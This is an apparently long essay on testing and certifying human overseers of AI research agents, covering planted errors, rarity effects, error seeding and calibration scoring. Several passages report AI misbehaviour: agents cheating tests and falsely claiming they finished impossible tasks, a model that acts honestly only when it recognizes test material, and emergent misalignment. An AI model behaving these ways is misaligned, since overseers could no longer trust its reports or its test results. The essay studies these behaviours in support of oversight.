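A research report would be easier to disguise than a crowbar, since a report is a set of files and the developer's agents produce them all day. The staff could plant an error in a sound report and put it in the overseer's queue under the name of an agent whose work she often reviews. They would have to get the timestamps right and supply a plausible history of drafts. If she asked the agent about its experiment, it would have to answer as if it had written the altered version.

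The developer must also ensure that a missed planted error does no harm. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped old mammograms into the daily work of a hospital's breast-screening service. They kept these cases out of the official records. The radiologists, who had all agreed to take part, were told that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report on it. A developer would need a similar safeguard so that, if the overseer accepted a report containing a planted error, nobody could cite that report in a safety case.

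Blind insertion is slow. At Houston's rate of 5 percent, an overseer who reads 20 reports a week would get one test a week. If half the tests contained flaws, collecting 20 flawed ones would take about 40 weeks. The overseer must also already have the job, so a developer could use blind tests to confirm or withdraw a certificate but not to decide whom to certify initially, unless newcomers served a probation in which someone else reread every report they accepted.

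### Flaws that are rare

About half the reports in an audit may be flawed, but in the overseer's regular work perhaps only one in ten or one in a hundred will be. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people searching pictures for a target, as baggage screeners do, missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

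Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, got much the same result, but found that a simple remedy could work. Twenty people looked for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them could press a key to change their previous answer.

| Share of displays containing a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
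|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often saw the rare tools but pressed the "absent" key too soon out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that this would affect radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. It should be even less likely to affect an overseer who spends two hours on a report.

The experiment by Evans and colleagues makes that argument less reassuring. They inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a clinic's cases over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1 percent of all cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 inserted cases in one laboratory session, half of which showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. Of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic, all six radiologists found seven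 in the laboratory, and at least one radiologist found each of the others. Their false alarm rate was also higher in the laboratory, 27 percent compared with 20 percent in the clinic, though that difference could be due to chance.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the share of cancers, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gap was due to rarity. This matters less to an examiner than to a psychologist, because a candidate who moves from an audit to a job goes through both changes at once. An examiner who relied on the laboratory session would have reported a hit rate of 88 percent for a group that achieved 70 percent in the clinic.

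The effect does not appear in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. Researchers also disagree about what causes the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention. That explanation would apply to slow reading as well as quick searching, since a reader's attention can easily lapse by her ninth uneventful report of the day. But these experiments all used pictures. An overseer often misses a flaw because she doesn't think to ask the question that would reveal it, and nobody knows how strongly rarity affects that kind of miss.

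A particular kind of flaw can be rare even when flaws in general are common. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from an airport-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of those that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognize. Still, an overseer who regularly catches bad statistics could be poorly prepared to notice a clue in a folder name if such clues appear in only one in a thousand reports.

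When flaws are rare, reviewers can miss a larger share of them and still miss fewer in total. At the miss rates that Evans and colleagues found, a reviewer of 1,000 reports would miss 60 of 500 flaws if half the reports were flawed, but 3 of 10 if 1 percent were. A developer whose agents make fewer mistakes is better off even if its overseers become less alert, but it can't assume that they will still catch 88 percent of the remaining flaws.

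An audit with a realistic share of flaws would be very long. If one report in fifty were flawed, a candidate would have to read 1,000 reports to see 20 flaws. Blind insertion avoids this because the candidate's ordinary work supplies the sound reports, as long as the developer adds few enough tests that flaws stay rare.

#### False threats in real bags

Airports have done something similar for decades, partly so that screeners see threats more often. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain that screeners see a message when they catch or miss a projected threat, and another if they raise an alarm over a bag with no projected threat, since the danger could then be real. In the United States, screeners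 whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in one display out of ten. When the researchers added extra displays with a T throughout the session and gave feedback on them, students found more of the ordinary Ts without raising more false alarms.

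In the next experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. Those for whom every planted target was the same letter got better at finding that letter but not the other one. A further experiment tracked the eyes of 32 people. In one block of trials the researchers planted one letter four times as often as the other, and hit rates rose from 68 to 76 percent. People looked sooner at shapes that resembled the letter planted more often, but they didn't examine more of the display.

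This suggests that planted errors would train overseers as well as test them. If a developer kept planting clues in folder names, its overseers would learn to check folder names. Their scores on blind tests would rise, and the developer might conclude that they had become better at finding flaws in general. To avoid this mistake, the developer should keep planting new kinds of error and score the first appearance of each kind separately.

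There are also ways to raise detection without planting targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. For a developer that already has two overseers read every report, the main reason to plant errors is to measure how well the overseers do.

### Real flaws that are unlike planted ones

Even if an overseer stays alert and flaws are common, she may miss them because they are harder to find than the errors planted in the audit. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect this in research by AI agents. They support their argument about how such research will develop with examples, but not with measurements of how well reviewers catch errors, and they acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

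They start with training for human approval, which removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the rest. Some invented figures show what this could do to a hit rate. Suppose an agent's reports contain 50 conspicuous flaws and 50 obscure ones, and a reviewer catches 90 percent of the conspicuous flaws and 20 percent of the obscure ones. Training then removes 45 of the conspicuous flaws but only 5 of the obscure ones:

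| | Conspicuous flaws | Obscure flaws | Reviewer catches | Reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 55 of 100 | 45 |
| After training | 5 | 45 | 13.5 of 50 | 36.5 |

The reviewer's hit rate falls from 55 to 27 percent, although her ability has not changed. The agent has also improved, since fewer flaws get past her. But an examiner who planted errors in the old mixture would still report a hit rate of 55 percent.

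Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not, so reviewers don't think to look for them. The file named "scheming_test.py" was one example. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that models can sometimes tell from subtle clues who wrote a text. If an agent wrote all the test conversations in the deception experiment, the trained model could recognize them as machine-written and be honest for that reason, even after someone had renamed the folder. A reviewer used to checking human work would have little reason to question the conversations' style.

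Agents can produce research much faster than people, so there are more errors to catch and reviewers are under pressure to hurry. An overseer who reads 20 reports in a 40-hour week has two hours for each, but if agents send her 200, she has 12 minutes. A certificate earned at two hours per report is weak evidence of how well she would perform at that speed, so the examiner should state how much time candidates had.

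Finally, Bowkis and colleagues expect that research on very capable AI may rely on arguments that people can't follow. The agents might use concepts with no human equivalent, or rules of thumb learned from more data than anyone could read. An examiner may still be able to show by experiment that such an argument's conclusion is false. But the examiner can't reasonably ask the candidate to explain the flaw if neither of them can tell which step failed, so an audit that requires explanations will leave such arguments out.

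#### Taking errors from real AI work

An examiner can answer part of this objection by using mistakes that agents have actually made. Impossible tasks are a good source, because any claim to have completed one must be false. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of samples. An examiner could give agents research problems with no solution and keep the most convincing reports of success. Other real flaws are found when an experiment fails to replicate, or when a study's original researchers check an agent's version of it.

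Bowkis and colleagues also suggest a red-team exercise in which one group prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another group looks for them with AI help. This would produce a catalog of the errors that reviewers miss and where each one is. The catalog would be especially useful for an audit because examiners could choose errors that experienced people had already missed.

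These methods would make an audit more like real work, but they have limits. The examiner can only collect real errors that somebody has found, and if people found most of them by rereading reports, the collection will contain mainly flaws that careful readers can see. The examiner should record how each error was found and favor those exposed by failed experiments, which are less affected by this bias. Agents told to hide errors may also put them in different places from where honest mistakes occur, and later agents may make mistakes that current ones don't.

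Other flaws appear only when reports are considered together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide some evidence that a new model is safe. The papers make a strong case if treated as independent, but all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, so if that theory is wrong, they all fail. Each paper may be correct within its own scope, so an overseer who reviewed them one at a time could accept all ten without making a mistake. To test whether she notices the shared theory, the examiner would have to give her the whole set and ask how much confidence it justifies.

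### Estimating how many flaws got through

Software engineers have a way to use planted errors that shows how much depends on their resemblance to real ones. In error seeding, they add known bugs to a program and let testers search it. The share of planted bugs that the testers find serves as an estimate of the share of real bugs they find. Applied to an overseer, the calculation is

estimated number of real flaws = real flaws found ÷ share of planted errors found

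Suppose a developer plants 20 errors in a large batch of real reports. The overseer finds 12 of the planted errors, or 60 percent, and also finds 9 real flaws. If she found 60 percent of the real flaws too, the batch contains about 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 of them, and she missed about 6.

Now suppose that real flaws are only half as easy to find. She then finds 30 percent of them, so her 9 discoveries imply about 30 real flaws, and she has missed 21. In general, let *k* be the chance that she finds a real flaw divided by the chance that she finds a planted one:

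| *k* | Share of real flaws found | Estimated real flaws | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 15 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 45% | 20 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 30 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 15% | 60 | 51 |

The overseer finds 12 planted errors and 9 real flaws in every row, so the developer can't use her results to determine which row is right. Planting more errors doesn't help with this. It only makes the 60 percent more precise, which is still worth doing, since with 12 out of 20 the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. Even with *k* at 1, that range implies a total of between 11 and 25 real flaws.

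To estimate *k*, the developer has to look for the flaws she missed. Suppose she accepted 100 reports, not counting the spoiled ones. The developer picks 25 of these at random, has a team rerun the experiments, and finds that 3 are flawed. That suggests about 12 of the 100 are flawed. Adding the 9 she caught gives about 21 real flaws, assuming one per report. She found 43 percent of the real flaws and 60 percent of the planted ones, so *k* is about 0.7.

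This estimate is rough, because 3 flawed reports out of 25 is compatible with anything from about 3 to 31 flawed reports among the 100. It also probably overstates *k*, since the team will miss some flaws too. If the trained model is honest only because it recognizes machine-written conversations, rerunning the experiment with the same conversations will give the same reassuring result.

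## Calibration checks

Suppose an overseer has accepted 100 reports, and the developer can afford to rerun the experiments in 25 of them. The developer would probably find more of the flaws she missed by starting with the reports she had doubts about, but her verdicts don't show which those are. She may have accepted one report that she thought had a 2 percent chance of being flawed and another that she thought had a 45 percent chance. If she states these probabilities, the people who rely on her can decide which reports need another look. For example, if a rerun costs $10,000 and always exposes the flaw, and acting on a flawed report would cost $500,000, a rerun is worth paying for whenever the chance of a flaw is above 2 percent.

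Overseers will eventually have to give probabilities. Bowkis and colleagues describe the end product of automated alignment research as a calibrated estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Making that estimate is a fuzzy task with no answer key, so an examiner has to check overseers' probabilities on questions with known answers.

### Two candidates and one score

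Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated thing turns out true. If a well-calibrated overseer gives each of 50 reports a 10 percent chance of being flawed, about five of them will be. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities of a flaw to flawed reports than to sound ones. The Brier score depends on both:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

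The outcome is 1 for a flawed report and 0 for a sound one. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose two new candidates read the same 100 reports, 30 of them flawed:

| | Stated chance of a flaw | Reports | Of these, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 30% | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Candidate B | 90% | 25 | 20 (80%) |
| | 10% | 75 | 10 (13%) |

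Candidate A is perfectly calibrated, but she gives every report the same figure, so an employer can't use her answers to decide which ones to recheck. Her squared gap is 0.49 for each flawed report and 0.09 for each sound one, for an average of 0.21. Candidate B is overconfident, since only 80 percent of the reports she rated at 90 percent were flawed, and 13 percent of those she rated at 10 percent were flawed. Her squared gap is 0.01 for 85 of the reports and 0.81 for the 15 she got badly wrong. Her average is 0.13, which is a better score than A's, and she is also the more useful overseer.

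The score has three parts. Everyone starts from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because 30 percent of the reports are flawed. Poor calibration adds a penalty, and discrimination subtracts a credit. For A both are zero. B's penalty is only 0.003 and her credit is 0.083. If she had corrected her overconfidence by saying 80 and 13 percent, her score would have improved only to 0.127. The examiner should therefore publish the parts as well as the total, because an overconfident person can still get a good total, and an employer would want to allow for the overconfidence.

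Squaring the gaps makes it pay to be honest. A candidate who believes that the chance of a flaw is *p* but writes down *q* can expect a score of

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

She can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when *q* equals *p*. If she believes something is 70 percent likely, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70 percent and 0.30 for claiming to be certain. If the examiner averaged the unsquared gaps instead, she would expect 0.42 for reporting 70 percent and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the test would reward exaggeration. Even with squared gaps, a pass mark weakens the incentive to be honest, because someone who expects to fall just short has little to lose by gambling on extreme probabilities.

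#### Rare flaws and small probabilities

Brier scores from different sets of reports aren't comparable. Someone who always states the true share of flawed reports as the probability of a flaw scores 0.21 when that share is 30 percent but 0.09 when it is 10 percent, so a score of 0.13 is better than this baseline on the first set and worse on the second.

A candidate can also be well calibrated in the examination but badly calibrated at work, where flaws are rarer. Suppose B takes a job where 5 percent of reports are flawed, and she still gives a 90 percent chance of a flaw to two-thirds of the flawed reports and one in 14 of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 reports, she will give that rating to about 33 flawed ones and 68 sound ones, so only about a third of the reports she rates at 90 percent will be flawed. To test for this, the examiner could give candidates two batches with different flaw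 rates, tell them roughly what the rates are, and see whether they adjust their confidence.

The score is also insensitive to errors in very small probabilities, which matter a great deal in safety work. If the true chance of a disaster is 1 percent, a forecaster who says 0.1 percent understates the danger tenfold, but her expected score is only 0.00008 worse than if she had said 1 percent. A logarithmic score, based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, penalizes such errors much more. But it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0 percent for something that then happens, so the examiner would have to forbid answers of 0 and 100 percent.

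### Doctors' confidence on easy and hard cases

Doctors' confidence often changes too little between easy and hard cases. When 118 American internists diagnosed four written cases, they got 55 percent of the easier ones right and 6 percent of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. The more confident they were, the fewer further tests they asked for. If overseers behave the same way, they will sometimes fail to request another experiment when a report needs one.

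*Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* reports a similar pattern. Accuracy fell from 70 percent on the lesion participants recognized best to 35 percent on the one they recognized worst, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.3. Confidence was more informative in *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience in Facial Melanoma*, where high-confidence diagnoses were right 76 to 80 percent of the time, whatever the participants' level of experience.

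One explanation for the poor results on hard cases is that people need to understand a problem to know whether they are likely to be wrong about it. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, which reports a small dermatology study, suggests this explanation. If so, a course that taught overseers to be modest in general would not help much, because they would not know when to be modest.

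Feedback may improve calibration on easier cases. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) had 125 Dutch interns diagnose 20 chest X-rays. Some received no feedback, some learned whether they were right, and some also received an explanation. On ten further X-rays without feedback, the groups got 49, 65 and 68 percent right, respectively. Confidence also tracked accuracy better in the groups that had received feedback, with R² values (0 for no relationship, 1 for a perfect one) of 0.12 and 0.19, compared with 0.05. On difficult cases, R² was 0.01 or 0.02 in every group, though the test included only two such cases. Staal and colleagues could not tell whether the interns had become better at judging their own accuracy or just at reading X-rays.

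No licensing body, in medicine or any other profession, is known to score candidates' calibration. An examiner of overseers would have no established pass mark to copy, and would have to look to risk analysis for experience in scoring experts' calibration.

### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed a method in the late 1980s for combining experts' judgments when data are lacking. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and the volcano on Montserrat. Each expert answers the client's questions and a set of calibration questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analyst knows them or will learn them later.

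For each question, the expert usually gives a low, a middle and a high estimate, chosen so that the true value has only a 5 percent chance of being below the low one and a 5 percent chance of being above the high one. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example of a question that 48 experts answered. They estimated how many of the 11,277 raw ground beef samples tested by American inspectors in 2016 contained salmonella. The answer was 200, while the experts' middle estimates averaged 533.

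The method gives each expert two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, measures calibration as the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. For example, if seven out of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90 percent ranges, that probability is only about one in 110,000. The second, information, is higher for narrower ranges. Without it, experts could protect themselves by giving very wide ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight in the combined answer, and gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff.

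Many experts do badly on the first score. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that experienced researchers give reliable probabilities.

#### The dispute over new questions

Weighting experts by their scores should give better answers than a plain average. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that it did so on the calibration questions in 32 of 33 studies. This shows little about new questions, because the comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result.

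Robert Clemen raised this objection and tried leaving out one question at a time, setting the weights with the others and predicting the missing answer. Weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng first found a significant advantage for weighting in 28 studies, and then no significant difference in 40. Cooke replied that the procedure is biased against his method. Leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the combined answer to that same question.

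Colson and Cooke instead set the weights with 80 percent of the questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting won in 26 of 33 studies on a combined measure of accuracy and information. With more data, Cooke and colleagues found that it won in 42 of 49. The weighted answers won because their ranges were narrower. Their statistical accuracy was lower, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights, so someone who cares most about calibration could reasonably prefer equal weights. It also matters that the method's originator helped write both analyses.

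Another result from Cooke and colleagues is more relevant to a certificate, because an examiner can certify individuals for calibration only if some people are consistently better at stating their uncertainty than others. They shuffled experts' answers at random within each panel to see how much the experts' scores would differ by luck alone. The real differences were far larger, which suggests that people do differ consistently in this skill, at least on questions from one field answered at about the same time.

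### Predicting unpublished experiments

For overseers, the best calibration questions are probably about experiments that have already produced results but that nobody has published. The examiner can mark the answers at once, and neither the candidate nor her AI tutor can have read them. The questions also require the kind of understanding an overseer uses when reading a report. In the report on deception, for example, the trained model lied in 2 of 100 conversations stored in a folder named "evaluation_07". An examiner could ask:

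- If the researchers rename the folder "batch_07" and repeat the test, what is the chance that the model will lie in more than 10 conversations?
- How many lies do you expect, and what range has a 90 percent chance of containing the result?
- If they leave the folder name alone but rewrite the conversations in another style, what is the chance of more than 10 lies?

A candidate who answers 60 percent to the first question has noticed that the folder name might matter and has said how much she thinks it does. One who answers 3 percent has probably missed the problem, even if she flagged the report for another reason.

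Unpublished papers are a good source of questions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to a conference but not made public, and had the original researchers grade the results. An examiner could do the same with human candidates, but ask for predictions instead of papers. The examiner would have to keep finding new questions, because one of the two papers was public soon after the experiment ended.

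#### How well researchers do

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which 25 natural language processing researchers read descriptions of two competing ideas and judged which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five people judged each of 45 pairs, which Wen and colleagues had chosen to be challenging. The majority was right on 22 pairs, no better than chance. Using only the most accurate person on each topic, picked after the results were known, raised the total to 27. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons got 29 right. With so few pairs, the researchers' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35 to 63 percent. They gave no probabilities, so the results don't show whether they knew they were guessing.

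If people can't predict such results at all, a test would only reward candidates who say 50 percent every time. But at least some machine-learning results are predictable. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to predict how 269 proposed changes would affect the scores of small machine-learning programs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82 percent of the time, and the R² between its predictions and the results was 0.49. The study had no human forecasters, and the models saw the exact code, which the language researchers did not. A model may well predict better than the candidate, so she has to take this test without AI. Trattner also lists probabilities among the things to measure in a delayed test without AI.

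A calibration check has to start with the prediction and compare it with what happened. Bansal and colleagues start with the result instead. They conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, because when a score moved by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted a move of about 1.2. But the published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of a given size, the real change averaged about 80 percent of it, so its predictions were slightly too large. Anyone who can't foresee everything will seem too cautious about the most extreme results, so an examiner who asked only about surprising experiments would mark down honest candidates.

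Researchers found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, could make it misbehave in general, and even say that AI should enslave humans. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. The examination should include questions about surprising results like this one, but only as often as such results occur in research. The simplest way to ensure that is to choose the experiments before anyone has seen the results.

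The questions must also specify the experiment precisely, so that candidates aren't marked wrong over a choice the question didn't mention. When Bansal and colleagues had two AI models carry out the same 66 ideas, the results were nearly identical for 58. Some of the others differed because the idea left choices open, such as which extra data to use.

#### Optimism

Researchers in other fields have given probabilities, and they were too optimistic. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked the leaders of 740 medical trials to forecast their own trials' results. For the 104 trials whose main results were available by the end of the study, the leaders had given the treatment an average 60 percent chance of success, and 43 percent succeeded. Their Brier score was 0.25, the same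 as for always saying 50 percent. Yet a randomly chosen successful trial had a 76 percent chance of having received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. The leaders had some knowledge of which trials would succeed, but overestimating their chances worsened their scores. Only 17 percent of those invited had replied.

People can also be too optimistic about other people's research. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 experts whether repeats of well-known experiments on mice would again find statistically significant effects. The experts gave an average probability of 75 percent, but none of the five repeats with results succeeded. Their mean Brier score, which also covered a question about the size of the effects, was 0.40, and the more confident experts did worse. The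 experts were also somewhat less accurate about studies in their own specialty. Because all five repeats failed, however, any pessimist would have scored well, so we can learn more from these results about the experts' optimism than about their ability to tell good studies from bad.

The record is better in some fields. According to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, people's pooled answers are quite good at predicting which findings in the social and behavioral sciences will replicate. Pooling removes many individual errors, so this is weaker evidence of any one person's accuracy.

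### Five studies that may be one

An overseer may give a good probability for each report and still combine them badly. Suppose five studies each favor the conclusion that a model is safe by 3 to 1, meaning that each result is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. If the studies are independent, the overseer can multiply the ratios: 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1. But if all five rest on the same observation, such as the 100 conversations in the "evaluation" folder, the last four add nothing and the combined ratio is still 3 to 1. For someone who began with even odds, the chance that the model is unsafe is 0.4 percent in the first case and 25 percent in the second.

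The examiner can turn this into an exercise with three versions, for different candidates. Every version contains five sound reports and states that each favors safety by 3 to 1. In the first, each report uses its own data, so the right answer is 243 to 1. In the second, all five analyze the same conversations under different file names, which a candidate can discover by opening the files, so the right answer is 3 to 1. In the third, three reports share their data and the other two each use their own, so the right answer is 27 to 1.

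In practice, the overseer will often suspect an overlap without being able to prove it. Suppose that each study would favor safety 90 percent of the time if the model were safe and 30 percent of the time if it weren't. The overseer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that all five rest on one observation, and an 80 percent chance that they are independent. The combined odds are then

(0.8 × 0.9⁵ + 0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3⁵ + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 10.5 to 1

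A candidate who averaged 243 and 3 in the same proportions would get 195 to 1. The right figure is much lower because an unsafe model is very unlikely to produce five favorable results if the studies are independent, but quite likely to if they are effectively one study. A modest suspicion of overlap therefore removes most of the reassurance that the four extra studies seem to provide.

Ordinary calibration scores don't show whether a candidate understands how errors in different reports are connected. Suppose she gives each of ten reports a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Over many such sets, she could be perfectly calibrated whether the errors are independent or the ten reports are always all right or all wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion in the first case and 10 percent in the second, and only a question about the whole set would show which she believes.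 Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI agents on collections of related events to see whether they combine evidence correctly, and people could take the same kind of test. They also warn that the connections can change suddenly, for example if many studies assumed that a model couldn't interfere with its own training and a new model learns to do so.

### Questions that resolve only after deployment

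Every question suggested so far has an answer that the examiner can get within weeks. But the overseer's most important probability estimates are about how a model will behave in use, perhaps years later and in situations nobody has tested. There is good reason to doubt that calibration on the short-term questions carries over to these estimates.

Calibration often fails to carry over even between questions that are much more alike. The trial leaders surveyed by Benjamin and colleagues also forecast whether they would recruit enough patients and finish on time. On average, they gave a 79 percent chance of recruiting enough patients, but only 43 percent of the trials did. They gave a 72 percent chance of finishing on time, but only 13 percent did. Their Brier scores were 0.38 for recruitment and 0.52 for timing, compared with 0.25 for their forecasts of the treatment's success. AI models also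 vary between tasks, and in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another. If calibration depends on knowledge, as the dermatology study suggests, it should be weakest on the questions people understand least, which include how a new kind of AI will behave.

Cooke's method faces the same difficulty. Its users assume that experts who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the client's questions, but Colson and Cooke acknowledge that the answers to the client's questions rarely become known. Their tests on held-out questions therefore compare performance on some calibration questions with performance on others. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about AI agents trained to predict the results of honesty tests for alignment. Such an agent might learn what drives a model's behavior, or only how models behave in those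 tests. Nobody can measure how well the skill carries over to the real task without some way of judging performance on that task.

A bad result is still informative. If a candidate is 95 percent sure of her answers about experiments she can read in full but is right only 70 percent of the time, an employer has little reason to trust her when she is 99 percent sure about a model's behavior next year. A good result is weaker evidence, but it removes that reason for distrust.

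The examiner can also choose questions closer to those an overseer faces. A developer has old safety reports and unpublished records of what the models did after release. Candidates could read the reports on an older model and estimate the chance that, within a year, users would find a way to make it give dangerous instructions, or that it would deceive a customer. The examiner could then check their estimates against the records. Like overseers, candidates would have to predict a model's behavior in use from its test results. But the older models were less capable and none caused a catastrophe, so the examiner still could not check anyone's estimate of the risk of one.

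Finally, the examiner can ask candidates for forecasts about current models over periods of a month, six months and two years, and score each forecast when it resolves. If an overseer's calibration gets steadily worse as the period lengthens, her employer should trust her longer-range forecasts less. Someone who finished training last month has no two-year record, so her first certificate should state the longest period over which anyone has checked her forecasts.

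## Who knows the right answers

Unlike short-term forecasts, many of an overseer's verdicts never turn out clearly right or wrong. If she accepts a safety case and no disaster follows, she may have judged well, or the developer may have been lucky. This suggests an argument against certifying overseers for the work where judgment matters most:

1. A test needs an answer key, a record of which reports are flawed and how.
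2. On fuzzy questions, the key can only come from the judgment of experts.
3. If the trusted experts are few or disagree, candidates pass by agreeing with the experts who wrote the key.
4. Therefore, on fuzzy questions, a certificate attests agreement with certain experts, who may be wrong.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each premise is open to challenge.

### Doing without a key

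Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, proposed a way to score experts when nobody has the right answers. They argue that an expert has to respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. Their index combines the two requirements:

index = variation between ratings of different cases ÷ variation between repeated ratings of the same case

Both kinds of variation are mean squares, the quantities that statisticians compare in an analysis of variance. To score overseers, an examiner could ask for the chance of a flaw in each report, then ask again some weeks later. Here are invented ratings from two candidates:

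| | Wavering candidate: first / second rating | Mistaken candidate: first / second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed report 1 | 90% / 60% | 10% / 14% |
| Flawed report 2 | 95% / 65% | 20% / 16% |
| Sound report 1 | 10% / 40% | 80% / 84% |
| Sound report 2 | 5% / 35% | 90% / 86% |
| Index | 4.5 | 411 |

The wavering candidate always rates the flawed reports above the sound ones, but her ratings move by 30 points between readings. The mistaken candidate thinks untidy files are a sign of a flaw, but here the sound reports are the untidy ones. He is wrong about all four reports, yet his index is about 90 times hers. If he subtracted every rating from 100, he would be right about all four, and his index would still be 411, because neither kind of variation would change. Weiss and Shanteau accept that a high score doesn't prove someone is a good judge, even though good judges get high scores.

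The evidence for the index is also mixed. Weiss and Shanteau report two studies in which it separated experts from other people. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups' index scores did not differ significantly and were unrelated to flight experience. Experience may not make pilots better at this task, so the result doesn't refute the index, but it is a reason not to use the index to choose overseers.

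A low consistency score is more useful than a high one. An overseer who accepts a report in March and flags the same report in June was wrong one of those times. If she reverses herself on 20 percent of reports, the examiner can work out without an answer key that at least 10 percent of her verdicts are wrong. She would probably remember a report that she spent two hours on, so the examiner would have to change its subject and figures while keeping the experiment's design. Repeated ratings can expose a poor judge, but the examiner still needs an answer key to pass anyone.

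### Where a key can come from

An examiner can often supply the key to a fuzzy question without an expert, by starting with an answer and building a difficult question around it. For example, someone reading the report on deception faces the fuzzy question of whether the experiment shows that the model is honest in ordinary use. The examiner who prepared the report has already run the model with both folder names and knows that it isn't honest in ordinary use.

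Besides unpublished experiments, whose results candidates can try to predict, there are four main sources of answers:

| Source | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Errors planted by design | Flaws that somebody thought of and could write | Flaws nobody thought of, including any already in the "sound" copies |
| Published claims later refuted | Real mistakes that convinced reviewers | Mistakes that nobody has exposed yet |
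| Models built with a known fault | Whether a candidate can tell a dangerous model from a safe one | Faults that nobody knows how to build |
| Verdicts by people who worked on the same question | Whether the design makes sense and the conclusion follows | Good approaches that those people reject |

#### Planted errors and refuted claims

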